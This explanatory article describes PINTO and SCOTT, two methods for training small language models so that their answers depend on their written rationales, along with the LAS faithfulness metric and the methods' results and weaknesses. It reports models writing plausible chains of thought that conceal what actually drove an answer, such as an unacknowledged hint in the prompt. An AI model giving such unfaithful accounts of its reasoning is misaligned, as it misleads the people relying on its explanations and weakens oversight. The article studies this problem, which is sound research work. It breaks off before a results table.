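# PINTO and SCOTT: Xiang Ren and Peifeng Wang's research on faithful chain-of-thought reasoning

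## What faithful reasoning means and how the two papers measure it

PINTO (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) and SCOTT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) are methods for training a small language model, a neural network that predicts text, so that its answer to a question depends on the written explanation that accompanies it. Peifeng Wang is the first author of both papers, and Xiang Ren is the last author, a place that in computer science usually goes to the senior researcher. Ren is an associate professor at the University of Southern California (USC) and leads its INK Research Lab, according to the USC Dornsife staff profile *Sean (Xiang) Ren, Ph.D*. Wang's résumé (2025) lists a doctorate at USC from 2019 to 2023, with Ren and Muhao Chen, a co-author of PINTO, as advisers. SCOTT came out of an internship at Amazon, and Ren is one of its two corresponding authors. PINTO appeared at ICLR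 2023, a machine-learning conference, and SCOTT won an Outstanding Paper Award the same year at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

One of the questions in the PINTO paper is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. The choices include a shirt pocket, an inkwell and a blotter. A model might choose the blotter and add that blotting paper absorbs ink well. That sentence is a rationale, a free-text explanation that supports an answer. A rationale that the model writes before it answers is a chain of thought. This rationale is true and fits the answer, but the model may not have used it to choose the answer. Datasets of such questions contain shortcuts, patterns in the training data that link a question's wording to the right choice, and a model that has learned them can answer from the question alone. SCOTT starts from the concern that a model may learn to write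 rationales and choose answers as two separate skills, even though it writes the rationale first. Correcting such a model's rationales would not correct its answers.

### Plausible, faithful, and two kinds of faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

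Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction rules out two ways of testing for faithfulness. Asking people whether a rationale looks right doesn't test it, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the rationale. Comparing rationales with the correct answers doesn't test it either, because a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that every explanation simplifies, so some mismatch with the model is certain and faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. PINTO and SCOTT accordingly treat faithfulness as a score that can be compared between models.

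*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, and two of them matter most here. Reliance, which the paper calls causal dependence, means that the answer changes when the rationale changes. Disclosure, which it calls completeness, means that the rationale states the influences that drove the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) divides much of the existing testing the same way. Some tests check whether the final answer depends on the chain, and others check whether the chain mentions the parts of the prompt that mattered.

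A model can easily show reliance without disclosure, or the reverse. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor guessed B. A model might take the hint, write a plausible argument for B that never mentions the professor, and then base its answer on that argument. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the model relies on the text, but the text omits the real cause. Or the model might truthfully write that it is going along with the professor, while the hint sets the answer directly. The answer would still be B if the text were deleted, so the model discloses the cause without relying on the text.

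Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put this more formally. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, information travels from P to C to A; a shortcut runs straight from P to A. Their version of reliance, which they call necessity, holds when perturbing C changes A. Their completeness condition is

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0,$$

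meaning that for someone who has already read the chain, the prompt holds almost no further information about the answer. They point out that the two are logically independent. The formula comes close to disclosure but isn't quite the same thing: in the professor example, the argument for B already settles the answer, so the prompt adds nothing, and yet the reader never learns about the hint.

Barez and colleagues define reliance a little differently. In one of their cases, a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely states that these add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning where it came from. They count this as a failure of causal dependence, because the written steps are not the real reason for the conclusion. The model could well pass under the narrower definition used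 above, if changing the last step back to 30 would also change the answer. PINTO and SCOTT train for this narrower kind of reliance. Failing to disclose the source of an answer is a separate and common problem. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment with answers planted in the prompt, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Earlier ways of producing rationales

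The PINTO paper describes three approaches that were in use by 2022 and finds a weakness in each.

*Fine-tuned self-rationalization* trains a single model to write the answer and the rationale together. Every training example needs its own rationale, which is expensive. The model also often answers less accurately than one trained on answers alone, since the same parameters have to serve two different goals. The rationale may have little to do with the answer, and it cannot influence the answer if the answer comes first. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) quote a warning from Narang and colleagues, who built a model of this kind, that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

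*Prompted self-rationalization* puts a few worked examples with rationales in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting is a method of this kind. It needs very little human writing and gave good accuracy, but in 2022 it generally worked only with models of more than 100 billion parameters, which are costly to run.

The remaining approach is a *pipeline*, in which one trained model writes the rationale and another reads it and answers. A network learns from an error signal sent backwards through its calculations. The rationale is plain text, and the signal can't pass through discrete words, so the second model's errors don't directly improve the first model's rationales. Accuracy can suffer, and the first model also needs human-written rationales to learn from.

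A pipeline can guarantee that the answer comes from the rationale if the second model is given only the rationale and the answer choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using CoS-E, a collection of human-written rationales for commonsense questions. One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model that isn't given the question has to infer it from this rationale. With human rationales, such a model chose correctly 84.84% of the time on the version of CoS-E with three choices, against 90.42% for a model that was also given the question. With five choices, the figures were 68.63% and 80.84%. Hiding the question therefore forces the model to use the rationale but lowers accuracy, while showing it lets the model ignore the rationale.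 PINTO and SCOTT both show the question and try to train the model not to take this shortcut.

### Simulatability and leakage

Both papers take their main measure of faithfulness from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). If a rationale carries real information about a model's behavior, an observer who reads it should get better at predicting the model's own answers, whether they are right or wrong. The observer is called a simulator and may be a person or a second model.

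Number the questions from 1 to $N$. For question $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 when a simulator that sees both the question and the model's rationale predicts the model's answer correctly, and 0 when it does not. The obvious score is the simulator's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}$$

Hase and colleagues saw two ways for this number to be high while the rationales were no good. The simulator might have guessed the answer from the question anyway. They therefore subtract its result without the rationale. If $b_i$ is 1 when the simulator is right from the question alone, and 0 otherwise, the gain on each question is

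$$g_i = a_i - b_i.$$

This is 1 if the rationale turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

The other problem is leakage, in which the rationale reveals the answer so directly that the simulator can answer from the rationale alone. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) includes examples from CoS-E. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the entire human-written rationale is "discount shop retail shop", and the right choice is "discount store". Another question asks what would no longer be true of a basketball with a hole in it. Its rationale says that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, which is a useful fact but doesn't name the choice "full of air".

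Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In a study by Sun and colleagues, people who saw CoS-E rationales without the questions picked the right answer 43% of the time. The two CoS-E figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the dataset, with three and five answer choices, and Hase and colleagues used a trained model's guesses instead of people's. Hase and colleagues did not think leaking made a rationale bad, since a sensible explanation often states its conclusion, but they wanted to keep leakage from outweighing everything else.

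Their solution begins with an indicator for each question, $k_i$, which is 1 if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone and 0 if it cannot. This splits the questions into a non-leaking group of size $n_0$ and a leaking group of size $n_1$. The next step is to average the gain within each group:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{k_i=0} g_i$$

$$\mathrm{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{k_i=1} g_i$$

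Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the plain mean of the two, whatever the sizes of the groups:

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 answers, 80 come with leaking rationales and 20 do not.

| Group | Answers | Correct without rationale | Correct with rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +20 points |
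| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All together | 100 | 70 | 84 | +14 points |

The plain gain is 14 points, but LAS is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5. Each answer in the small group counts four times as much as one in the large group. The two cases where a non-leaking rationale misled the simulator therefore cancel half of the large group's 20-point gain.

The original experiments included a similar but more extreme case. On SNLI, the task behind e-SNLI, one of the models Hase and colleagues tested wrote rationales that let the simulator predict 93.72% of the model's answers. The model's LAS was −15.83, because its non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the simulator. Human rationales scored 4.31 on the same task and 14.73 on commonsense questions. Jia and colleagues later made something close to the leakage indicator into a requirement. They call a chain of thought "sufficient" if an outside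 model can tell the answer from the chain alone.

### Checking the simulator against people

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, as the simulator. They trained it on the first model's answers and randomly withheld the question or the rationale during training, so that it could make all three kinds of prediction. To check whether it was a fair substitute for a person, three of them did the simulator's task on 600 data points, which took 1,800 responses.

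The human and T5 simulators agreed fairly well on leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.53 and agreement in 468 of the 600 cases. The correlation was only 0.29 for the gain from an individual rationale. The rationale helped the T5 simulator in 159 cases, but it also helped the human in just 50 of those. Often the person could already predict the answer from the question. People were also better at predicting people's answers, and models were better at predicting models' answers. LAS from a model simulator is therefore a reasonable guide to averages over many questions but a poor guide to any single rationale.

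They also collected 902 crowdworker ratings of rationale quality. The ratings barely correlated with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this counts little against LAS, because the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### How PINTO and SCOTT use these tools

PINTO follows the original LAS method, including its T5-Base simulator. SCOTT uses the larger T5-large, and the LAS formula printed in the paper is the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it, with no leakage step. On the invented example above, that formula gives 14 where the original gives 5, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. SCOTT also uses the measure with the correct answer as the thing to predict, to check whether the rationales it trains on support their answers.

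Both papers also test reliance more directly, by altering the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. If accuracy barely falls when the rationale is damaged, the model was probably not using it.

The questions come from five public sets, all of which call for knowledge that the question does not supply:

- CommonsenseQA has five choices per question and covers everyday concepts, like the blotter.
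- StrategyQA has yes/no questions with unstated steps, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries.
- OpenBookQA, in PINTO only, has four choices and combines an "open book" of facts with common sense.
- QASC has eight choices, and the right one follows from putting separate facts together.
- CREAK, in SCOTT only, has true-or-false claims that test common sense about particular entities.

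The official test answers for these sets were not public, so both papers tested on the development sets and held back part of the training data for tuning. Random guessing gets half the questions right on StrategyQA and CREAK but only one in eight on QASC, which is one reason that scores, including LAS, mean little when compared across sets.

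## PINTO: one model writes rationales, a second learns to use them

PINTO is a pipeline of two language models. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, writes rationales, and T5-Base, which has 220 million, reads them and picks an answer. Wang and colleagues train only T5-Base. They say they leave GPT-NeoX frozen because fine-tuning a model of that size takes too much computation, and because a model that never trains on the questions can't pick up the shortcuts in them.

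### A rationale for every choice

The prompt gives GPT-NeoX about seven solved examples, including the blotter question. Each example has a question, its answer choices, a sentence such as "The answer is blotter" and a short human-written rationale. The prompt then gives a new question, its choices and one of those choices as the answer to explain, and GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for it. This is repeated for each choice, so a CommonsenseQA question gets five rationales and a QASC question gets eight. Nothing in the prompt indicates which of the new question's choices is correct.

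GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for each choice because a single rationale usually leaks one of the answers. With only one, GPT-NeoX would in effect determine the answer, and T5-Base would only have to copy it. With one for each choice, T5-Base still has to decide. The design assumes that GPT-NeoX will produce accurate knowledge for a choice if and only if that choice is correct, because true facts that support a wrong answer ought to be hard to find.

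One of the published examples asks where to put leftover cake. For "refrigerator", GPT-NeoX wrote that a refrigerator is used to store food. For "quandry", a nonsensical choice, it made up a place for putting things. For "oven", it wrote that an oven is used to bake cakes. That is true, so accuracy alone doesn't separate the right choice from the wrong ones here. T5-Base has to distinguish baking a cake from storing the leftovers. PINTO answered "refrigerator", while the same pipeline without PINTO's special training answered "oven".

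People who compared 100 of GPT-NeoX's CommonsenseQA rationales with human-written ones rated them nearly as factual (0.91 against 0.94) and nearly as good at supporting the answer (0.87 against 0.90), but less complete (0.65 against 0.82). The ratings measure the rationales' plausibility, not whether T5-Base uses them. That depends on how T5-Base scores the choices and how it is trained.

### Scoring the choices

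To score choice $a_i$, T5-Base reads the question $q$, the full set of choices $A$ and the one rationale $r_i$ that GPT-NeoX wrote for that choice. T5-Base doesn't then write an answer freely. The program feeds it the words of the choice, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and records how probable the model finds each. The plausibility score is the average of the logarithms:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|} \sum_{j=1}^{|a_i|} \log P\left(t_i^j \mid t_i^1, \dots, t_i^{j-1}, q, A, r_i\right)$$

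Here $t_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of the choice and $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by the length keeps long choices from losing just because they contain more tokens. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(a_i \mid q, A, R) = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\rho_j}}$$

$R$ stands for all the rationales together. If a question had two choices of one token each, and the model gave those tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the softmax would yield 75% and 25%. The choice with the highest probability is PINTO's answer.

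Ordinary training does nothing to stop T5-Base from ignoring the rationale and answering from the question. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} = -\sum_i Q_i \log P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is short for the softmax probability of choice $a_i$, and the target $Q_i$ is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. The loss falls whenever the correct choice becomes more probable, whether the model got there through the rationale or through a shortcut.

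### Training on damaged rationales

PINTO adds a second loss, computed on deliberately damaged rationales. For each batch of training questions, it randomly picks one of two kinds of damage. *Token masking* blocks T5-Base's attention to the whole rationale, to imitate a model that ignores it. (Wang and colleagues didn't replace the words with mask symbols because T5 was pretrained to predict the text that such symbols replace.) *Token replacement* swaps 30% of the rationale's tokens for random ones from the whole vocabulary, to imitate a model that misreads it.

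With a damaged rationale, the model should be less sure of itself. The second loss therefore uses a softer target, produced by label smoothing, a standard technique that moves some of the target probability from the correct answer to the others:

$$Q'_i = (1 - \epsilon)\, Q_i + \epsilon\, U_i$$

$U_i$ usually spreads the probability evenly over the choices, and $\epsilon$ sets how much of it to mix in. Take five choices and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The target for the correct choice is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and for each of the other four it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If $P'_i$ is the probability that the model gives choice $a_i$ when the rationales are damaged, the second loss is

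$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c-reg}} = -\sum_i Q'_i \log P'_i,$$

and training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

This is a weak form of counterfactual training. Suppose a model relied entirely on the rationale. With the rationale masked, it would give each of the five choices 20%, and its second loss would be 1.61. A model that still put 92% on the correct choice would have a second loss of only 0.39. The second loss discourages certainty, but it strongly favors a model that can answer correctly from the question alone over one that needs the rationale. An even spread minimizes this loss only when $\epsilon = 1$.

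Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 on CommonsenseQA and judged 0.1 a good balance between accuracy and faithfulness. Faithfulness, as measured by LAS, peaked at 0.8, where accuracy was lower, though the results showed no clear trend. SCOTT uses a stronger loss, which trains the model to change its answer when the rationale argues for a different one. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) manipulate attention during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewards, to make the written reasoning contribute to the answer.

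### The main results

The experiments used four of the question sets described earlier: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and QASC. Each score is an average over four training runs with different random seeds. *Standard training* and *Dropout Context* are the most important comparison methods because they use the same two models and the same rationales as PINTO. Both leave out the second loss, but *Dropout Context* randomly hides the question during training so that T5-Base has to use the rationale. NILE is an earlier pipeline by Kumar and Talukdar whose rationale writer, a model with 3 billion parameters, learned from human-written rationales, which came with only two of the four sets.

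| Accuracy / LAS | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base without rationales | 58.68 / – | 58.12 / – | 55.85 / – | 35.58 / – |
| GPT-NeoX alone, prompted | 38.41 / 11.66 | 55.31 / 1.09 | 33.80 / 14.67 | 32.61 / 32.01 |
| NILE | 57.60 / 18.23 | 57.31 / 2.17 | – | – |
| Standard training | 59.48 / 18.75 | 57.11 / 1.50 | 56.65 / 17.03 | 37.50 / 37.91 |
| Dropout Context | 59.64 / 20.40 | 51.45 / 0.62 | 57.55 / 18.76 | 35.37 / 37.54 |
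| PINTO | 61.67 / 24.22 | 60.87 / 3.35 | 58.85 / 18.02 | 37.82 / 38.98 |
| PINTO, masking only | 60.46 / 17.44 | 59.12 / 1.74 | 58.35 / 13.06 | 37.39 / 34.06 |
| PINTO, replacement only | 60.38 / 22.54 | 58.72 / 2.11 | 58.10 / 18.01 | 37.47 / 34.61 |

On CommonsenseQA, adding rationales under standard training raised accuracy by 0.80 points, and the second loss added another 2.19. This second gain is much larger than the variation between seeds, which had standard deviations of 0.31 for PINTO and 0.41 for standard training. LAS rose from 18.75 to 24.22. GPT-NeoX, which wrote all the rationales, scored only 38.41% when prompted to reason and answer by itself. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a reported accuracy of 73.50%, but its LAS was just 1.38.

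The standard, Dropout Context and PINTO pipelines all use the same rationales, so a difference in LAS between them can't come from better rationales. PINTO's answers on CommonsenseQA agree more closely with those rationales, which was the goal of its training.

Wang and colleagues expected that a model that uses its rationales would do better on unfamiliar questions, because shortcuts learned from one dataset should help little on another. They trained on one dataset and tested on another, in five combinations, and PINTO scored highest in all of them. When trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on OpenBookQA, it scored 34.90%, against 31.05% for standard training and 32.05% without rationales. When trained on QASC and tested on CommonsenseQA, it beat standard training by only 0.32 points, less than the variation between seeds. Oddly, both PINTO and T5-Base without rationales did better on QASC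 after training on CommonsenseQA than after training on QASC itself (42.25% against 37.82% for PINTO). The low scores on QASC may therefore be due more to its training data than to the difficulty of its questions.

PINTO also stayed ahead on CommonsenseQA when the models had only a fraction of the training data, and its lead grew as the data shrank. In another test, the trained models received human-written rationales in place of generated ones. All of them improved, and PINTO improved the most. This is some evidence that a person could correct the model by correcting its rationale. But the test was a favorable case, because people wrote these rationales to explain the known right answer, and someone trying to correct a model in use wouldn't always know the answer.

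### Weaker results

PINTO was 0.32 points more accurate than standard training on QASC, but this is no evidence of an improvement because PINTO's standard deviation between seeds was 1.48. On StrategyQA, it was 2.75 points more accurate than T5-Base without rationales, but both methods varied by more than 2.5 points between seeds. On OpenBookQA, Dropout Context's LAS was 0.74 points higher than PINTO's. Wang and colleagues report the spread between seeds for accuracy but not for LAS, so it's hard to say whether LAS differences of about a point are meaningful.

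Masking alone gave a lower LAS than standard training on three of the four datasets, with a drop of about four points on OpenBookQA. This is probably because the softened target still rewards the model for putting most of its confidence on the right choice when the rationale is hidden, which teaches it to do without the rationale. Replacement gave a higher LAS than masking on every dataset. Wang and colleagues write that it generally gave better accuracy too, but in their results masking was slightly more accurate on three of the four. On QASC, each kind of damage alone lowered LAS by more than three points relative to standard training, but the two together raised it by one. They suggest that the two kinds cover different ways of misusing a rationale. This would explain why the combination beats either alone, but not why each alone does worse than standard training.

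They repeated the main experiment with RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) in place of T5-Base. PINTO again had the best accuracy on all four sets, with clearer margins on OpenBookQA (72.6 against 69.9 for standard training) and QASC (56.32 against 53.64). Its LAS on CommonsenseQA was 29.36, below both standard training (29.50) and Dropout Context (30.13), and on QASC it was slightly behind Dropout Context. So the gain in accuracy carried over to a second model better than the gain in measured faithfulness did.

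A further experiment changed the rationale writer. The scores are for CommonsenseQA, with T5-Base choosing the answers:

| Rationale writer | Parameters | PINTO accuracy | PINTO LAS | Standard training LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 61.10 | 14.63 | 13.64 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 60.73 | 16.09 | 15.81 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 61.67 | 24.22 | 18.75 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 61.32 | 23.54 | 22.99 |

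Using GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 to write the rationales changed PINTO's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, although GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger. Wang and colleagues had predicted that better rationales would lead to better answers. Human-written rationales did, but if GPT-3's rationales were better than GPT-2's, they made little difference to the answers. The table also shows that the headline LAS result depended on which model wrote the rationales. PINTO's advantage over standard training was 5.47 points with GPT-NeoX and less than one point with each of the others.

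### The stress test

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the trained models relied on the rationales, using CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They gave GPT-NeoX a different, randomly chosen question with the original answer choices, then passed the resulting rationales to the trained models.

| Points of accuracy lost | Standard training | Dropout Context | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.88 | 2.06 | 2.62 |
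| OpenBookQA | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.55 |

PINTO lost the most accuracy on both sets, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its training made the rationales more faithful. The ranking of the three methods is fair, although Dropout Context is close behind on CommonsenseQA, but the losses are small. With rationales written for the wrong questions, PINTO still got about 59.05% on CommonsenseQA, more than T5-Base got with no rationales. If PINTO had depended entirely on its rationales, and the mismatched ones had been useless, its accuracy would have dropped to the 20% expected from guessing. That would have been a loss of almost 42 points, about sixteen times the actual loss.

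The test may understate reliance on the rationales. The mismatched rationales were still about the original choices, and a sentence about refrigerators storing food might appear whatever the question was. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would also cancel out in the accuracy figure. The number of answers that changed would have been more informative, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

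Even so, these results are hard to explain if PINTO relied strongly on the rationales. On CommonsenseQA, PINTO scored 2.99 points higher with the right rationales than T5-Base did without any, and wrong rationales lowered its score by 2.62 points. The rationales seem to have decided a small share of the questions, while T5-Base could answer most of the rest from the question and choices. The second loss also encourages this, since it rewards the model for staying right when the rationale is damaged. Wang and colleagues claim that PINTO is more robust to noisy rationales, yet greater sensitivity to bad rationales counts as a success in the stress test. These aims are in tension, though a model might achieve both by ignoring a few garbled words but reacting to a change of subject.

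### Which rationale explains the answer?

PINTO produces several rationales per question, but the LAS formula takes only one. Wang and colleagues don't say which choice's rationale they showed to the simulator. It was probably the one for the answer PINTO picked. GPT-NeoX wrote that rationale to support that choice, so it would often point to the answer whether or not T5-Base had used it. The leakage adjustment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because leaking rationales still make up half of the score. If the simulator saw all the rationales, LAS would instead measure whether the whole set lets an observer work out which choice PINTO prefers. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning* (2026) uses a related idea in a training method called REMuL, which rewards a model when other models, given the beginning of its reasoning, continue to the same answer.

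The difference matters in one of PINTO's examples, a StrategyQA question that asks whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. For "yes", GPT-NeoX wrote that astronauts have died in space and cited the *Challenger* explosion. For "no", it wrote that the first astronaut to die was Yuri Gagarin, who died in a plane crash. The rationale for "yes" therefore supports "no", contrary to the assumption that accurate knowledge appears only with the correct choice. The rationale for "no" is about a death outside spaceflight, and Gagarin wasn't the first astronaut to die.

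Wang and colleagues contradict themselves on this example. In their discussion, they call "yes" the correct choice and its rationale sound. In their results table, they mark "yes", the answer from standard training, as wrong and "no", PINTO's answer, as right. The table is correct, since the *Challenger* crew did not survive.

PINTO may well have used the rationales to reach "no". T5-Base scored "yes" together with the *Challenger* text, which contradicts "yes", and a model that understood the text would have given that choice a lower score. It could also have answered from the question alone, since a question that asks whether *every* astronaut survived suggests a "no". Either way, the rationale attached to the answer is the one about Gagarin's plane crash. Someone who read only that rationale would not learn why "no" is correct or, if PINTO did use the *Challenger* text, why it answered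 "no".

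## SCOTT: distilling reasoning that the student then follows

SCOTT needs a large model only during training, whereas PINTO needs the large GPT-NeoX every time it answers a question. SCOTT uses a form of distillation in which a large teacher model writes rationales for the training questions, and a smaller student model learns from them to write its own rationale and then an answer. The student writes a single rationale per answer, so nobody has to work out which of several explains the choice.

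Other researchers had already distilled rationales in this way, mainly to make small models more accurate or cheaper to run. Wang and colleagues found two faults in the usual procedure. First, teachers often write rationales that don't support the answer, even when the prompt contains the right answer. In a sample of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. GPT-3's explanation of why a Bengal cat couldn't survive on pancakes alone just restated that it couldn't. For a question about aloe and petroleum products, it wrote that aloe is a plant, that plants are made of cells, and so on down to atoms. A student trained on such pairs learns to give answers that may have little to do with its rationales.

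The other fault is that the student can ignore even a good rationale and answer from shortcuts in the question. SCOTT changes how the teacher generates rationales and gives the student a second kind of training example.

### Words that depend on the answer

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picking one, over and over. Greedy decoding, the usual choice for a teacher model, always picks the most probable token. Many tokens are probable regardless of the answer, so a rationale made of them can be fluent without supporting the answer.

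SCOTT uses contrastive decoding, which runs the teacher twice for each token. One run has the right answer $a^*$ in the prompt. The other has a substitute $a'$, either an empty string or a wrong answer. The measure of interest is how much likelier the right answer makes a token:

$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ is a prompt with a few solved examples, $q$ is the question and $t_{<i}$ is the rationale so far. The teacher then picks the token with the highest total of

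$$\log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t_i \mid a^*).$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.20 with either the right answer or the substitute. Its $G$ is 0, so its total is log 0.20, or −1.61. Another token has a probability of 0.15 with the right answer and 0.03 with the substitute. Its total is −1.90 + 1.61 = −0.29, so it is chosen, although greedy decoding would have picked the first token. The log-probability term keeps the text readable. A token with a probability of 0.0001 with the right answer and 0.00001 with the substitute would have a larger $G$ than either, but its total would be −6.91.

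One StrategyQA question asks whether Sam Harris worships Shiva. With greedy decoding, GPT-NeoX generated the premises that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, followed by the conclusion that Harris does not worship Shiva. The conclusion is correct, but the premises support the opposite answer. With contrastive decoding, the model generated the premises that Shiva is a Hindu god and Harris is an atheist.

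A question about whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension went less well. Contrasting with the wrong answer produced a rationale that gives the recommended daily sodium intake as 2,400 mg, puts a dozen pickles at about 0.5 g, and concludes that they would not be good for hypertension. But 0.5 g is only about a fifth of 2,400 mg, so by these figures the pickles seem, if anything, harmless. Salt is relevant to a "no" answer, and the formula rewards words that go with the answer, but it can't check whether they support it. Raters still preferred this rationale to the greedy one, which was about calories.

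Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales, with these results:

| Share of rationales | Greedy | Contrast with empty string | Contrast with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Adds new information | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Supports the answer | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The annotators' agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the gap between the two contrastive versions may not be reliable. Even with the best version, 37% of rationales did not support the answer, the same share as in the GPT-3 sample that motivated the method. GPT-3 is far larger than GPT-NeoX, but the students still learned from many rationales with this fault.

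Wang and colleagues also used LAS to measure how much the teacher's rationales helped a simulator predict the right answer, and they gave the exact scores in an earlier version of the paper. On CommonsenseQA, greedy rationales scored 12.4, human ones 16.5, and contrastive ones 18.7 with the empty string and 21.1 with a wrong answer. Contrastive rationales scored higher than both greedy and human ones on all four datasets. The researchers also wrote that greedy rationales were less consistent with the answers than human ones, but this holds only for CommonsenseQA and QASC. On StrategyQA, greedy rationales scored 26.0 and human ones 15.2.

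Some of the contrastive gain may come from leakage. A word that names the answer becomes much more likely once the answer is in the prompt, so the formula favors it. SCOTT's version of LAS does not adjust for leakage.

### Training the student on wrong answers

The student first gets ordinary training on the teacher's rationales and the right answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{factual}} = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}),$$

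summed over the tokens of the rationale and the answer. The student can do well on the answer tokens by using shortcuts in the question.

For the counterfactual training, the teacher receives a wrong answer $a'$ as if it were right and writes a rationale $r'$ for it. The student then receives the question and $r'$, and has to give $a'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

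This loss covers only the answer tokens, so the student gets no practice in writing false rationales. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. In the paper's example, the question is whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The answer is no with the ordinary rationale that the wildcat does not prey on them, but the student has to answer yes when given the counterfactual rationale that it does.

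PINTO assumes that GPT-NeoX would struggle to find good support for a wrong choice. SCOTT needs the same model to write a convincing case for a wrong choice, though the case doesn't have to be true.

The two methods also train the model to respond very differently when the rationale changes. PINTO damages the rationale and slightly lowers the target for the right answer, to 92% in a five-choice question. SCOTT moves the whole target to the answer that the new rationale supports. For example, if the right answer to a yes/no question is "no" and a student puts 90% on "no" regardless of the rationale, its loss on the answer word is 0.11 on the ordinary example and 2.30 on the counterfactual one, for a total of 2.41. A student that puts 90% on whichever answer the rationale supports has a total loss of 0.21. A student that ignores the rationale can get no lower than 1.39, which it reaches by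 putting 50% on each answer.

That calculation leaves out the keyword, [Counterfactual] or [Factual], that Wang and colleagues put before both the question and the student's output to avoid confusing the student about its task. On a yes/no question, the wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one, so a student could work out the answer from the question and reverse it whenever the keyword is [Counterfactual]. It would score well on both kinds of example without using the rationale. Reversal doesn't work with five or eight choices, because the teacher's wrong answer is chosen at random and the student can identify it only from the rationale. Even then, the student could learn to use rationales only when the keyword is [Counterfactual].

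The released code uses the factual keyword in every test, including those with edited rationales. This makes the tests a fair check on whether the training carries over, and the editing results below suggest that much of it does. The paper doesn't report results for a version trained without the keyword. It also doesn't report a test that gives the student a coherent argument for a wrong answer in factual mode, which would have been the most direct test of whether the training achieves its purpose.

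### Faithfulness and accuracy

The experiments used GPT-NeoX as the teacher, partly because contrastive decoding needs the probability of every token and the model is publicly available. The students were T5-3B models. The scores are from the earlier version and are averages over five runs with different random seeds. "Counterfactual" marks students that were also trained with the second loss.

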